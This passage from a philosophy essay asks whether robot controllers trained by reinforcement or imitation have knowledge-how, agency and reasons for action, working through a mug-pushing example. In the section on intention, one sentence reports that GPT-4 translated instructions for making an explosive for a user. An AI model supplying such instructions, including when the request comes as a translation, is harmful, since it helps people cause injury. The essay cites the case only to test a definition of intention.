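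Khalaj thinks that this condition for success is too strict. Susan, who has spent years in the royal household, knows how to address the Queen, but she gets so nervous in the Queen's presence that she mispronounces the words. He concludes that knowledge-how requires an ability, but that something can prevent a person from exercising it. If a robot knew how to grasp, it might likewise keep that knowledge when its gripper jammed. Hornsby, in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*, goes further and separates knowledge-how from ability. Someone may know how to do fifty press-ups, because she knows how to do one and how to count, without ever having had the strength to do fifty.

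A more serious problem for anti-intellectualists is that someone might have a reliable ability without knowledge-how. John Bengson and Marc Moffett describe Irina, a novice skater who is badly mistaken about how to perform a jump called the salchow. She believes that it starts from the front outside edge of the skate, when it really starts from the back inside edge. But a neurological abnormality changes her movements without her noticing, so whenever she tries to do the jump her way, she performs it correctly. She seems reliably able to do a salchow without knowing how.

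Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, agree that Irina lacks this knowledge but deny that she has the ability. They compare her to a man with a device in his head that, unknown to him, reliably gives him true beliefs about the temperature. Many epistemologists deny that he gets the temperature right through an ability of his own, because the device isn't integrated with the rest of his psychology. Irina's abnormality isn't integrated with hers either, because her movements don't fit her understanding of what she is doing.

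Carter and Czarnecki reply that if her false belief instead plays no part in the jump, it is no longer clear that she lacks knowledge-how. If Chopin had wrongly believed that one note of his *Minute Waltz* should be an A, but the belief had never affected his playing, he would still have known how to play it.

Something similar to Irina's abnormality could happen to a robot. Suppose that, after training, one of the robot's motors develops a fault that shifts every movement two centimetres to the left, and that the mugs in its new workplace happen to stand where this helps. The robot succeeds reliably, but not through the ability it acquired in training. If the fault had been present throughout training, the controller would have learned to use it, and the case for counting the result as the robot's own ability would be much stronger.

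Pavese offers a different counterexample. Miriam, blind since birth, is expert at a number game whose rules exactly match those of chess, though she has never heard of chess. When she gains her sight and comes across a chessboard, she happens to assign numbers to the pieces and squares in a way that makes her moves legal and good. She could now play chess, but Pavese thinks she doesn't know how to play it. Carter and Czarnecki answer that the relevant ability is to play chess intentionally, which Miriam lacks because she can't intend to play a game she has no thoughts about.

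This answer makes the theory less favourable to robots than it first appears. If knowledge-how requires the ability to do something intentionally, a high success rate is not enough to show that a robot has it. The robot must also be shown to act intentionally. Carter and Czarnecki acknowledge that anti-intellectualists have to explain this ability without relying on propositional attitudes, or treat it as basic. They regard the claim that a computer knows how to cool itself down as merely "honorific". An anti-intellectualist who disagrees could accept a less demanding kind of ability, but would then need another way to exclude Irina and Miriam.

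### Practice in reinforcement learning

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply Ryle's distinctions to machines. They begin with the difference between a glass's fragility and a dog's ability to sit on command. The glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, even if nobody ever drops it. The dog acquired its ability through practice and will gradually lose it if its owner stops giving the command.

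Kasirzadeh and McGeer think rule-based programs are more like the glass. A chess program with hand-written rules may lose to the same strategy repeatedly without developing a response. A reinforcement learner starts with random trials and uses feedback to improve, so they think it acquires something like an agent's abilities. QT-Opt's arms followed a rule-based program first and then a learned one.

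But Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe practice as intentionally attempting something and adjusting in response to feedback, and it isn't obvious that a robot exploring at random intends anything. Their contrast between following hand-written rules and learning through practice also leaves out robots trained by imitation. π0.6 doesn't follow hand-written rules for its tasks and didn't learn those tasks through practice, whereas its successor π∗0.6 did practise. If practice determines what kind of ability a system has, these two controllers have different kinds of ability despite their very similar designs.

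Kasirzadeh and McGeer find that even reinforcement learners differ from skilled humans in four ways, one of which is how they acquire their abilities. People learn in varied surroundings, often from teachers who anticipate their mistakes, whereas a system may learn to rely on features of its training data that don't matter elsewhere. But engineers can copy everything one system has learned into another.

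A musician needs practice to stay good, but a trained network keeps its abilities without it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that the constant change in human brains may also help people cope with a wider range of conditions.

People are less reliable when they are tired, distracted or anxious. Artificial systems avoid these problems but can fail when conditions differ only slightly from training, often in situations that would not trouble a person. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. A dog that always sits for its owner but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition that isn't very robust. Simpler reinforcement learners have similar dispositions.

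The remaining difference is adaptability. A competent driver can adjust to an unfamiliar car, or to driving on the other side of the road, with little practice. More advanced artificial systems can transfer some of what they have learned to new tasks, but according to Kasirzadeh and McGeer they often need more training to do so.

Because of these differences, they classify the abilities of reinforcement learners as a third, "blended" kind, alongside human habits and skills. They leave open whether a system with this unusual combination of features has knowledge-how and whether it can respond to reasons. A program may switch to a better strategy because it brings more reward, without understanding why the strategy is better.

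A learned controller can be copied, and the new copy can do everything the original can, although it has never practised. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact physical duplicate of a skilled creature would share its abilities. So practice may be how agents normally acquire abilities, but it can't be part of what it is to have one.

### Knowledge-how without a rationale

In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies (2024) holds that deep neural networks have knowledge-how but generally lack what he calls "knowledge with a rationale". He compares them to Ryle's witty person, who can make good jokes and recognise bad ones but can't give a recipe for them. Similarly, when programmers tried to build expert systems in the 1970s, the experts they questioned often couldn't say what rules they followed.

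Gillies uses an example from Leibniz to illustrate knowledge with a rationale. The ancient Greeks and Romans had always seen day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, and they could have concluded that this happens everywhere, but it does not happen near the poles. Astronomy explains why the pattern holds in most places and where it fails, whereas more observations from the Mediterranean would only have reinforced the mistake.

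A robot that has learned to push mugs away from the edge is in a similar position. Pushing may have led to easier grasps in training, but someone who understands friction could also predict that pushing will be riskier on a wet table. The robot has no such explanation to draw on, and may do badly unless its training included wet tables. It may still have knowledge-how, since many skilled people can't explain their methods either. But Gillies's usual test for knowledge-how, asking someone to perform the task, is too generous, because Irina would pass it.

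In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington reverse intellectualism by arguing that knowing a fact is a kind of knowing how. To know that the mug is near the edge is to know how to represent this fact, base the representation on the fact, store traces of the representation and use it to guide action when needed. Such knowledge is explicit if the agent can easily put it into words and implicit otherwise. An animal without language can therefore have implicit knowledge of facts.

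On this view, a robot could have both a trained capacity and knowledge of facts. If it learned in training to represent where mugs are and use this to guide its movements, and if these capacities amount to knowledge-how, the robot would know facts because of what it knows how to do. But not every useful response to a camera image would qualify. Piccinini and Hetherington require a system of internal states that corresponds to the things it represents, and some of these states must be able to occur when those things aren't currently affecting the senses. Their example is the blind spot in each eye, where the visual system fills in what is probably there.

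Piccinini and Hetherington also treat neural computation as a form of knowledge-how, which an anti-intellectualist might reject. Carter and Czarnecki, for example, deny that someone with only a brain stem would know how to do whatever her reflexes reliably did. If knowledge-how must belong to an integrated agent, Piccinini and Hetherington need to show that the agent, not just part of its brain, knows how to represent things.

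### Controllers that have stopped learning

Ryle claims that a skilled agent is "still learning," but engineers often fix a robot controller's parameters, or weights, at the end of training. The robot can then pick up a mug thousands of times without any attempt changing how it will respond to the next mug. By Ryle's standard, its ability looks more like a habit than a skill.

In the mug example, suppose the robot's stored values are 0.81 for pushing and 0.60 for a direct grasp, and someone replaces the table with a slippery one that looks the same. The next push sends the mug over the edge, which ends the trial without a reward. If the robot were still learning, with a learning rate of 0.5, the value of pushing would fall to 0.405 and it would grasp directly next time. With its values frozen, it will keep pushing mugs off the table.

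One response is that Ryle didn't mean learning as a strict requirement but, on Bäckström and Gustafsson's reading, was describing what kind of thing a skill is. A clown with extraordinary natural talent might trip skilfully on his first attempt. It would still make sense to ask him how he learned to do it, even if he answered that he never had to, whereas the question would make no sense for a reflex. We can also ask how a robot learned to grasp, but this doesn't show that the robot has a skill, because Bäckström and Gustafsson mean the kind of learning that develops a pupil's judgement.

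A better response is to imagine a pianist whose injury prevents her from ever improving or acquiring new habits, but who plays as well as before and can still adjust to an unfamiliar piano. She surely still knows how to play. This suggests that continued learning is not necessary for knowledge-how, though it may be necessary for skill in Ryle's full sense. Her ability to adjust seems to matter more here than continued learning.

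A robot with fixed weights can also adjust while it is working. QT-Opt, for example, can follow an object that slips. A controller with a memory of recent events can also correct for earlier attempts. If its last two grasps landed too far left, it might aim further right on the third. Its weights haven't changed, but the record of its earlier attempts is now part of the input. When the engineers clear this memory, the robot will make the same mistake again, whereas a change to its weights would have lasted.

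A controller's adjustments within an episode still depend on what training has prepared it to do. Kasirzadeh and McGeer doubt that a skilled person's brain could contain in advance all the responses a skill may require. They think people cope with so many situations because practice keeps changing their brains. A frozen controller's network doesn't change, so it must already be able to produce a suitable response to whatever situation arises. Experiments can test how wide a range of situations such a network can handle.

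### Contests with people and changed test conditions

Drone racing shows how well a frozen controller can perform. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system trained largely in simulation and then raced against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology also beat human champions in a competition in Abu Dhabi.

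Swift had to respond within fractions of a second to its changing position and speed, so it was not replaying a fixed sequence of movements. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that human pilots can often carry on after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do. Human pilots also cope with changes in lighting, while Swift's vision system relied on the track looking much as it had in training. Swift was extremely good at flying in the conditions it had trained in, which is what Kasirzadeh and McGeer call a strong disposition, but the races did not test how robust that disposition was.

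Table tennis is a better test of adjustment because each opponent plays differently. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) had a robot play 29 people it had never faced. It won 13 matches, beating all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players but none of the advanced ones. The robot had a set of trained strokes and a separate controller that chose between them. During a match, this controller tracked how well the strokes were working and adjusted its choices, but the strokes stayed the same. The robot was therefore still learning which strokes to use, and this is closer to Ryle's description of skill than anything Swift did during a race.

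Vision-language-action models often do well on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. But the test scenes closely resemble those in the training demonstrations, so a model can score well by repeating what it has seen. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) created *LIBERO-PRO* to check for this by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks fell to as low as 0% on the changed ones. Some still made grasping motions when a different object had replaced the target, as if from habit.

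*LIBERO-Plus*, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), varies conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting, the arrangement of objects and the arm's starting position one at a time. Modest changes reduced some models' success rates from 95% to below 30%, and changes to the camera angle and starting position were especially harmful. These models had strong dispositions that were not robust. Fei and colleagues also found that training on more varied demonstrations made a model much more robust, so the range of a controller with fixed weights depends heavily on what its training included. Both benchmarks are simulated, though, and their results apply to the models tested in 2025, not to every such controller.

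Changing the instructions had little effect in either study. In *LIBERO-PRO*, some models made the same movements when the instruction was replaced with nonsense, and Fei and colleagues found that models often ignored the instruction altogether. When such a model picks up a cup after being told to, this is therefore weaker evidence that it knows how to pick up cups in particular. If it would have reached for the same place under any instruction, its success shows only that it had learned what to do in that scene.

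## The view that predicting outcomes is enough for acting for reasons

A robot that works out where each movement would lead before it moves seems a better candidate for acting for reasons than one that reaches for the same place under any instruction, which shows little sign of acting on a consideration. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Patrick Butlin (2023) defends this idea for systems that learn by reinforcement. He assumes that agency comes in several forms, and argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the most minimal one. He also argues that those that search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The two claims need separate defences because a system could be an agent without acting for reasons.

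### What makes a reinforcement learner an agent

An earlier paper, *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022), gives the fuller argument about minimal agency. It starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour counts as action only if the system learned to produce it in response to some feature of its surroundings. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet and likes the taste. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects this state to pecking. Because the state's correlation with red pellets helps to form this connection, Dretske says that the bird comes to believe that a red pellet is there, and that this belief governs its pecking.

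Butlin objects that Dretske's theory also implies that AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, is an agent. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects this pattern to the label "panda". Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin thinks this is because its outputs have no consequences for it. The label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training only compares each label with the correct one. By contrast, a reinforcement learner's movements change the situation it faces next, and it has to learn to exploit this.

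He therefore requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. The process must use information about which inputs follow which outputs, and its function must be to promote feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

Q-learning meets this condition without looking ahead. When the mug robot's stored value for pushing rose from 0.40 to 0.605, the increase came entirely from the value of the position that the push had led to. Butlin also counts systems that store even less as meeting it, such as those that use Monte Carlo control. These systems average the reward that followed each movement over many episodes, without representing the situations in between.

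Other systems fail the condition even though they are good at collecting reward. In a bandit problem, a system tries options with unknown rewards, and its choices don't affect the situation it faces next. On Butlin's view, learning which option gives the most reward is not enough for agency. The grasping system that QT-Opt outperformed seems to be in this position, since it learned to predict only whether the next grasp would succeed. Butlin also excludes a planner whose programmers supplied its model of the world, because it has learned nothing. A robot that calculated every push from hand-written physics could predict outcomes very well without being an agent, so on his view prediction is enough only in a system that has also learned.

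*Agency as a functional kind*, published later in *Mind & Language* (2026), makes a more demanding proposal. It identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. On this definition the value-based mug robot isn't an agent, because it doesn't predict where the mug will end up. Butlin has a reason to look beyond what happens inside a system when it chooses. A network that learned Atari games by Q-learning does hardly more reasoning before each output than AlexNet does, but the two produce their outputs for very different reasons, and one has to look at their training to see this.

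### Robots trained only by imitation

Butlin's view has consequences for many current robots, because they are trained by imitation, which is a form of supervised learning. He denies that a network trained to reproduce everything a reinforcement learner does is an agent. The reinforcement learner makes its movements because they lead to reward, while the copy makes them because they match its training examples. The movements' usefulness explains the copy's behaviour only by explaining where those examples came from.

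On this view π0.6 is not an agent, because its training took no account of what movements led to. Its language model doesn't change this, since Butlin argues that learning to predict the next word doesn't produce an agent either. π∗0.6 would be an agent, because although its last stage of training was supervised too, the advantage labels made the process as a whole sensitive to instrumental value. π0.7 folds laundry about as well as π∗0.6 but probably would not be an agent. It learned partly by imitating π∗0.6, so it resembles Butlin's copy, although people had also scored the recordings for quality.

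Butlin accepts such verdicts because he thinks agency depends on history. He would even deny that a perfect replica of a human, formed by chance in a swamp, was immediately an agent. He also holds that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after engineers stop its training, since its outputs still result from the right kind of process.

It is harder to say which histories a robot can inherit. Suppose engineers copy the weights of π∗0.6 into a second robot. It would be strange to deny that this robot is an agent merely because it has never practised, so the history of the original presumably carries over. But the history of π∗0.6 also shaped π0.7, through the recordings. Butlin could reply that training adjusted the copied weights in light of consequences, whereas the training of π0.7 ignored consequences. This difference in origin would be more convincing as a difference in agency if it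 affected what the robots can do now. A trainee who copies the waiter's push without knowing its purpose can watch what happens to the mug and stop pushing if it doesn't help. Once their weights are fixed, neither an imitator nor a reinforcement learner can learn from its results in this way.

### From searching forward to acting for reasons

Butlin argues that planning controllers that have learned their models act for reasons, because they represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals" (quoted in Dung, *Understanding Artificial Agency*). For the mug near the edge, such a model predicts that a push will bring the mug to a safer position and that a grasp there will succeed nine times in ten. These facts favour pushing, given the goal of lifting mugs, and the controller pushes because it represents them.

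A simple algorithm called R-Max can do this with only two tables. One records what follows each action in each state, and the other records the reward to expect in each state. To choose an action, R-Max works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the most rewarding one. In the mug example, it would calculate 0.9 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.81 for pushing. The value-based controller stores the same number, but R-Max derives it from separate entries for what a push does, how often a grasp succeeds and the reward for a lifted mug.

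On Davidson's theory, this separation made a planner look more promising than a value-based controller. The planner's prediction can also be true or false, even though the table contains no sentences. If Butlin is right, a robot can act for a reason with propositional content without representing that content in a sentence-like format.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have a test for whether an animal acts on the current value of an outcome. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then injected some rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they had eaten the earned food, and others after they had eaten the free food. Over several such pairings, the rats came to eat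 less of the food that preceded the illness.

The rats then returned to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered food. If the nauseating food had still arrived after each press, the rats could have learned from that to stop pressing. Without the food, they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had separately learned about the food. The rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than the rats averse to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference.

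Longer training can remove this sensitivity. In experiments Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 food pellets pressed the lever less once the food made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats without the aversion. Many psychologists now explain the first group's behavior as goal-directed, using a model to anticipate outcomes, and the second group's as habitual, relying on stored values.

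The same test distinguishes the two mug robots. Suppose lifting a mug no longer has any value, and engineers update the planner's table of rewards to match. The planner recalculates the value of pushing as 0.9 × 0.90 × 0 = 0 and the value of a direct grasp as 0.60 × 0 = 0. If each movement also carried a small penalty, it would stay still. The value-based controller has no separate entry for the value of a lifted mug. It still has values of 0.81 for pushing and 0.60 for grasping, so it pushes.

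If the value-based controller is still learning, it needs three unrewarded trials to change course. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first push leaves the value of pushing at 0.81, because the safer position still has a stored value of 0.90. The grasp that follows earns nothing, which halves the value of grasping from that position to 0.45. On the second trial, the value of pushing falls to about 0.61, which is still above the 0.60 for a direct grasp, so the robot pushes a third time. It doesn't try a direct grasp until the fourth trial, and that grasp also earns nothing.

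A planner also has to find out that the outcome has changed. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes a later test in which Dickinson and Bernard Balleine made a rat averse to a sugar solution by making it ill, kept it away from the solution until it recovered, and then gave it back the lever. The rat pressed as vigorously as a rat that liked the solution, but once some arrived, it avoided the solution and stopped pressing. Butterfill thinks the rat still wanted the sugar because it hadn't discovered its aversion, and he takes this as evidence that its pressing had a purpose.

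Taken alone, the rat's behaviour is weak evidence for this, because a controller with stored values would also press at first and stop after a bad result. Adams and Dickinson's experiment is better evidence. Their rats had encountered the food again between bouts of illness, and they pressed less even though pressing brought them nothing bad. Similarly, rats that learned to press for an unfamiliar food when full didn't press more when hungry unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. It seems that rats often need to experience an outcome to learn its new value, but can then use that value at the lever straight away. A planner that learns about rewards only by receiving them would behave in much the same way. It would keep pushing mugs until it had held one and earned nothing, whether or not it had pushed that mug first.

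### A controller that takes its goal as an input

Some controllers can change their behavior as soon as their goal changes, without predicting anything. Suppose engineers train a single network on many goals and give it the current goal along with the camera image. When the goal is to lift the mug, the network assigns a value of 0.81 to pushing and 0.60 to a direct grasp. When the goal is to leave the mug where it is, the network assigns the highest value to staying still. If someone switches from the first goal to the second while the robot is pushing, the robot stops immediately. It does this without a predictive model or search, because training has already taught the network what to do under each goal.

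This robot passes one version of the devaluation test if the goal input is updated to reflect the change and the new goal is similar enough to those in training. If the input is still "lift the mug" when lifting has stopped earning reward, the robot pushes as before.

Some planners, however, fail the test. A planner may look only one step ahead and use a stored value to judge the position it expects to reach. It predicts that a push will move the mug to the safer position, looks up the stored value of 0.90 for that position, and calculates a value of 0.81 for the push. If lifting becomes worthless, the calculation gives the same result until the stored value changes, so the robot keeps pushing even though it looks ahead.

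Devaluation is therefore good evidence about search in rats only if we can rule out other ways they could be flexible. Anyone who uses forward search to decide which systems act for reasons has to explain why search matters, since a system can respond to a new goal without it.

The best answer is that a planner can use one prediction for many goals. Suppose someone puts a rubber mat on the table, so mugs no longer slide. After a few failed pushes, the planner's model predicts that pushing will leave the mug near the edge. The value of pushing is now at most 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so the planner grasps the mug directly. If its next goal is to clear a space on the table, it uses the same prediction to rule out sliding the mug aside. The controller with a goal input has to learn separately that pushing has become useless for clearing space. In a neural network, some of what it learns about one goal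 may carry over to others, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

The mat example gives Butlin's boundary some support. The reason to push is that pushing moves the mug, and only the planner has a state that represents this fact and changes when it stops being true. The controller with a goal input represents what it should achieve and which movement to make, but not how the two are connected. This claim covers only the standard design, though, and a network trained without a model might develop something like planning internally.

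Vision-language-action models also receive their goal as an input, in the form of an instruction, but those that act the same when the instruction changes would fail even the easier version of the test.

Animals can respond to changes that are harder to explain in this way. Rats learned to associate a lever with a very salty solution that they had always found unpleasant. Once they were short of salt, they approached the lever before tasting the solution again. Even if we treat the need for salt as a goal input, a network that has learned responses only to familiar goals doesn't explain this, because the rats had no earlier experience of that need to learn from.

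### Intention without a model

Those who think purposeful action doesn't require planning find Butlin's boundary too strict. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) compare controllers without a model to what Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast, effortless part of human thinking. They admit that psychologists dispute whether the mind is divided into two systems. But people often act without deliberating, and we still regard many of these actions as intentional.

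Ashton and Franklin's more specific argument uses a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Planning is not part of the definition. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reinforcement learner wants what its reward function rewards, and that training plays the part of the belief by making an action more likely because it leads to reward. They concede that this may be too loose a use of "belief", since the controller can't predict the effects of its actions.

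Duff also proposes a test of failure, by which an agent intends those effects whose absence would make her action a failure in her own eyes. Ashton and Franklin think a stored value could provide something similar, because a controller can do worse than its stored values predicted. Suppose the mug robot pushes and the mug doesn't move. Its best expected result is now 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is 0.081 short of the stored 0.81. If the mug drops off the table and the trial ends, the shortfall is 0.81. But it would also be 0.81 if a passer-by took the mug and ended the trial, so the shortfall measures how badly things went but doesn't identify which effect was missing.

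Ashton and Franklin accept that the controller alone doesn't determine what it intends. They conclude that we can perhaps call such a system intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment. This is a reasonable way to work out what a robot's behaviour is for, but it is less clear that the resulting intention belongs to the robot. The comparison with human habits doesn't help. Markus Schlosser, the philosopher they rely on, holds that a habitual action is intentional only if a conscious intention initiates it or the agent consciously formed a relevant intention in the past. As far as anyone can tell, a mug robot without a model meets neither condition.

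Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a definition of intention that helps identify which effects an agent aims at. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still have a reason to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

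For a choice between two policies, the main condition is:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with outcome O fixed as it would be under π]

Here U is the agent's utility, π is its policy and π′ is an alternative policy. The outcome O must also contain nothing unnecessary, so that side effects don't count as intended just because they accompany something the agent wants.

Under this definition, the robot intends to move the mug to the safer position. Pushing is worth 0.81 and a direct grasp 0.60, but a direct grasp would be worth 0.90, more than pushing, if the mug were guaranteed to be in the safer position. The scratch that pushing leaves on the varnish is a side effect, because a direct grasp guaranteed to leave the same scratch would still be worth 0.60. The robot also doesn't intend to prevent a fall, although that is the purpose people would most naturally attribute to it. If every fall were guaranteed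 to be a harmless slip instead, but grasps were no more likely to succeed, a direct grasp would still be worth 0.60.

These calculations use our knowledge of the table. Ward and colleagues' main definition uses the agent's own causal model, which a planning controller has and a value-based controller lacks. They therefore add a behavioural definition, which requires only that the system change its behaviour when the outcome is certain to occur anyway. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In training, one agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, no longer headed for the end once the coin was in front of it, so by this test it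 intended to get the coin.

All the mug robots could pass this behavioural test. If the mug is already in the safer position, any well-trained controller, including one with a goal input, will skip the push. A thermostat also passes, since it leaves the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents. They prove that it agrees with their main definition if the system responds optimally to every relevant change and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

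Real systems don't meet these conditions, and the test can then give strange results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive for a user, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how, but the added sentence may have just made the request look more suspicious. The test can help identify which effects a robot's behaviour depends on, but it can't show that the robot represents any of them as a reason.

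It is also unclear whether planning controllers form intentions in the sense that matters to philosophers of planning. Michael Bratman holds that an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts reasoning about how to do it. A controller that recalculates after every movement never settles what to do in this way. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that reinforcement learning casts doubt on Bratman's claims that intentions come before planning and that they turn attention from ends to means. If so, constant recalculation would not by itself show that a robot lacks intentions.

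### Whether acting for reasons requires awareness of them

The opposite objection to Butlin is that forward search is not enough. Dung thinks that asking whether a system is an agent hides too much, and proposes a profile with five dimensions: how far a system pursues goals, how far it acts without prompting and relies on its own learning, how directly it affects the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. A value-based robot would score well for its direct effect on the world and be capable of at least minimal planning, because it has learned to value a push for what it makes possible. A robot with a learned model would score higher for goal pursuit, since it evaluates outcomes separately from actions.

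Dung thinks Butlin's argument establishes only this higher score. Predicting outcomes and choosing between them makes a system's pursuit of goals more sophisticated but doesn't make the system act for reasons. Dung points out that the human brain also calculates the outcomes of possible movements, using motor representations that people can't reflect on or experience. If such calculations were enough, the adjustments that keep someone's hand steady could count as intentional actions.

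The comparison with motor calculations is a weaker objection for a robot than for a person. A person's motor calculations serve her beliefs and desires, so we can deny that they contain her reasons. In a planning robot, the search may be the highest level of control. One could conclude that the robot has no reasons of its own, or that its search might contain its reasons because it isn't just part of a larger system.

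According to Dung, a system that predicts outcomes would act for reasons if it also had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. By beliefs he means states that carry information, combine with one another and with different motives, and change in response to evidence. He thinks some planning systems might meet these conditions for belief. The mug planner meets some of them, because it can use the same prediction about pushing to pursue different goals and can correct that prediction after an unsuccessful push. It can't reflect on whether its reasons are good, but Dung leaves open whether reflection is necessary, so his account doesn't show that the planner fails to act for reasons.

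Butterfill gives an argument for requiring awareness. He distinguishes actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable from actions that happen partly because the agent finds them reasonable, and he counts only the second kind as done for reasons. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer up Sarah, who likes lilies and also appreciates being given any flowers. Either fact would justify buying them, so something has to determine which was his reason. Some philosophers say it depends on Ashwin's state of mind. Others, such as Ruth Millikan, say it depends on the conditions under which actions of this type have normally succeeded, whatever Ashwin thinks about them. Butterfill believes each theory is right about some actions.

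Millikan's theory fits the value-based robot well. The robot's pushes led to lifted mugs because grasps succeed more often away from the edge, and this is why training made it push. That fact about grasps could therefore be a reason for the push, even though the robot doesn't represent it. But this reason depends entirely on the action's history, and Butterfill doesn't count an action with only this kind of reason as done for a reason in the stronger sense.

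The planner represents the relevant fact, but Butterfill argues that even acting on a belief isn't enough for acting for a reason. He imagines Richard, who wants a subordinate to think well of him and shows her favour because he believes she is rich. Richard also thinks that rich people are not impressed by favouritism, but he can't help himself. His belief that she is rich causes the action without giving him a reason for it. Butterfill infers that an agent's state of mind can determine his reasons only if he has some understanding of how they could justify what he does.

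A defender of Butlin can reply that the planner differs from Richard. The planner pushes because it ranks pushing above the alternatives, and it bases that ranking partly on its prediction of how the push would serve the goal. Nothing similar connects Richard's belief to his purpose. This seems to be a good reply to the example, since it explains how a prediction can support an action without the agent having any thoughts about justification.

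But in another of Butterfill's cases, Tom wants to impress Ayesha and overtakes another car recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. We can understand this as irrational only because Tom acts against his own view of what he should do to achieve his purpose. A standard planning controller can't be irrational in this way. If it takes an action with a lower score, that is because its designers made it explore or because something has malfunctioned, and it has no further standard that it fails to meet.

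This shows that Tom can do something the planner can't, but it doesn't follow that everyone who acts for a reason must have Tom's kind of awareness. Butterfill himself describes people who see that the last bus is about to leave and start running. They may not have considered whether they are running to reach the bus in time or to get the driver to notice them and wait. He classes their actions with those of rats and infants, which are purposive but not done for reasons in his sense. The planning robot's push would be in the same class, if the robot has a purpose at all. The robot would even have one advantage over the runners, because engineers could look up which of the two outcomes it had predicted.

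## What an action value represents

Engineers could also look up the value-based robot's score for a push, which is 0.81 in the mug example. It is less obvious what that number represents. It might be a prediction of the reward that will follow a push, an instruction to push, or both. It might also have no content and cause the push the way a voltage makes a motor turn. The answer matters because most accounts of acting for a reason require at least a belief, and a state without content can't be a belief.

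### Predictions and instructions

Anscombe pointed out that a grocery list can be an instruction for what to buy or a record of what someone has bought. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses this example to distinguish directive from descriptive representations. A shopping list is directive, so if it doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper should change what is in the bag. An inventory is descriptive, so if it doesn't match, she should change the list.

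While the robot is learning, its 0.81 works like an inventory, which is corrected to match the stock. If pushes start to bring less reward than that, Q-learning lowers the number until it matches the reward. This supports reading the number as a prediction, as does the definition of an action value.

The instruction reading is harder to defend. A value of 0.81 leads to a push only if no other movement has a higher value. If another movement scored 0.90, the robot would not push, and nobody would conclude that it had disobeyed an instruction. On this reading, the stored value of 0.60 for a direct grasp would also be an instruction, and the robot would be ignoring it every time it pushed.

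Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes instructions from mere triggers. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen around the body, but they don't instruct the blood to do so. On Ward's account, a state that shapes behaviour represents an outcome only if it can help bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Fine changes in the state must also produce fine changes in the outcome. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex can qualify because it can lead the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions.

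The value of pushing meets neither criterion well. It can only prompt a push. Lowering it from 0.81 to 0.70 doesn't change what the robot does, but lowering it to 0.50 makes the robot grasp instead. The command that the controller sends after comparing the values is a better candidate for an instruction. If the command is to move the gripper three centimetres to the left, the joint movements needed may depend on where the arm starts. Changing the distance to four centimetres moves the gripper slightly further. So the robot may well contain an instruction, but it is the result of comparing the values, not one of them.

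### Both at once

Millikan argues that some representations are descriptive and directive at the same time, and she names them after the two-headed pushmi-pullyu in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her simplest example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food, which means both "there is food here" and "come and eat". The chicks move in direct response to the call, without first forming a belief about food, recalling that they want to eat, and working out where to go.

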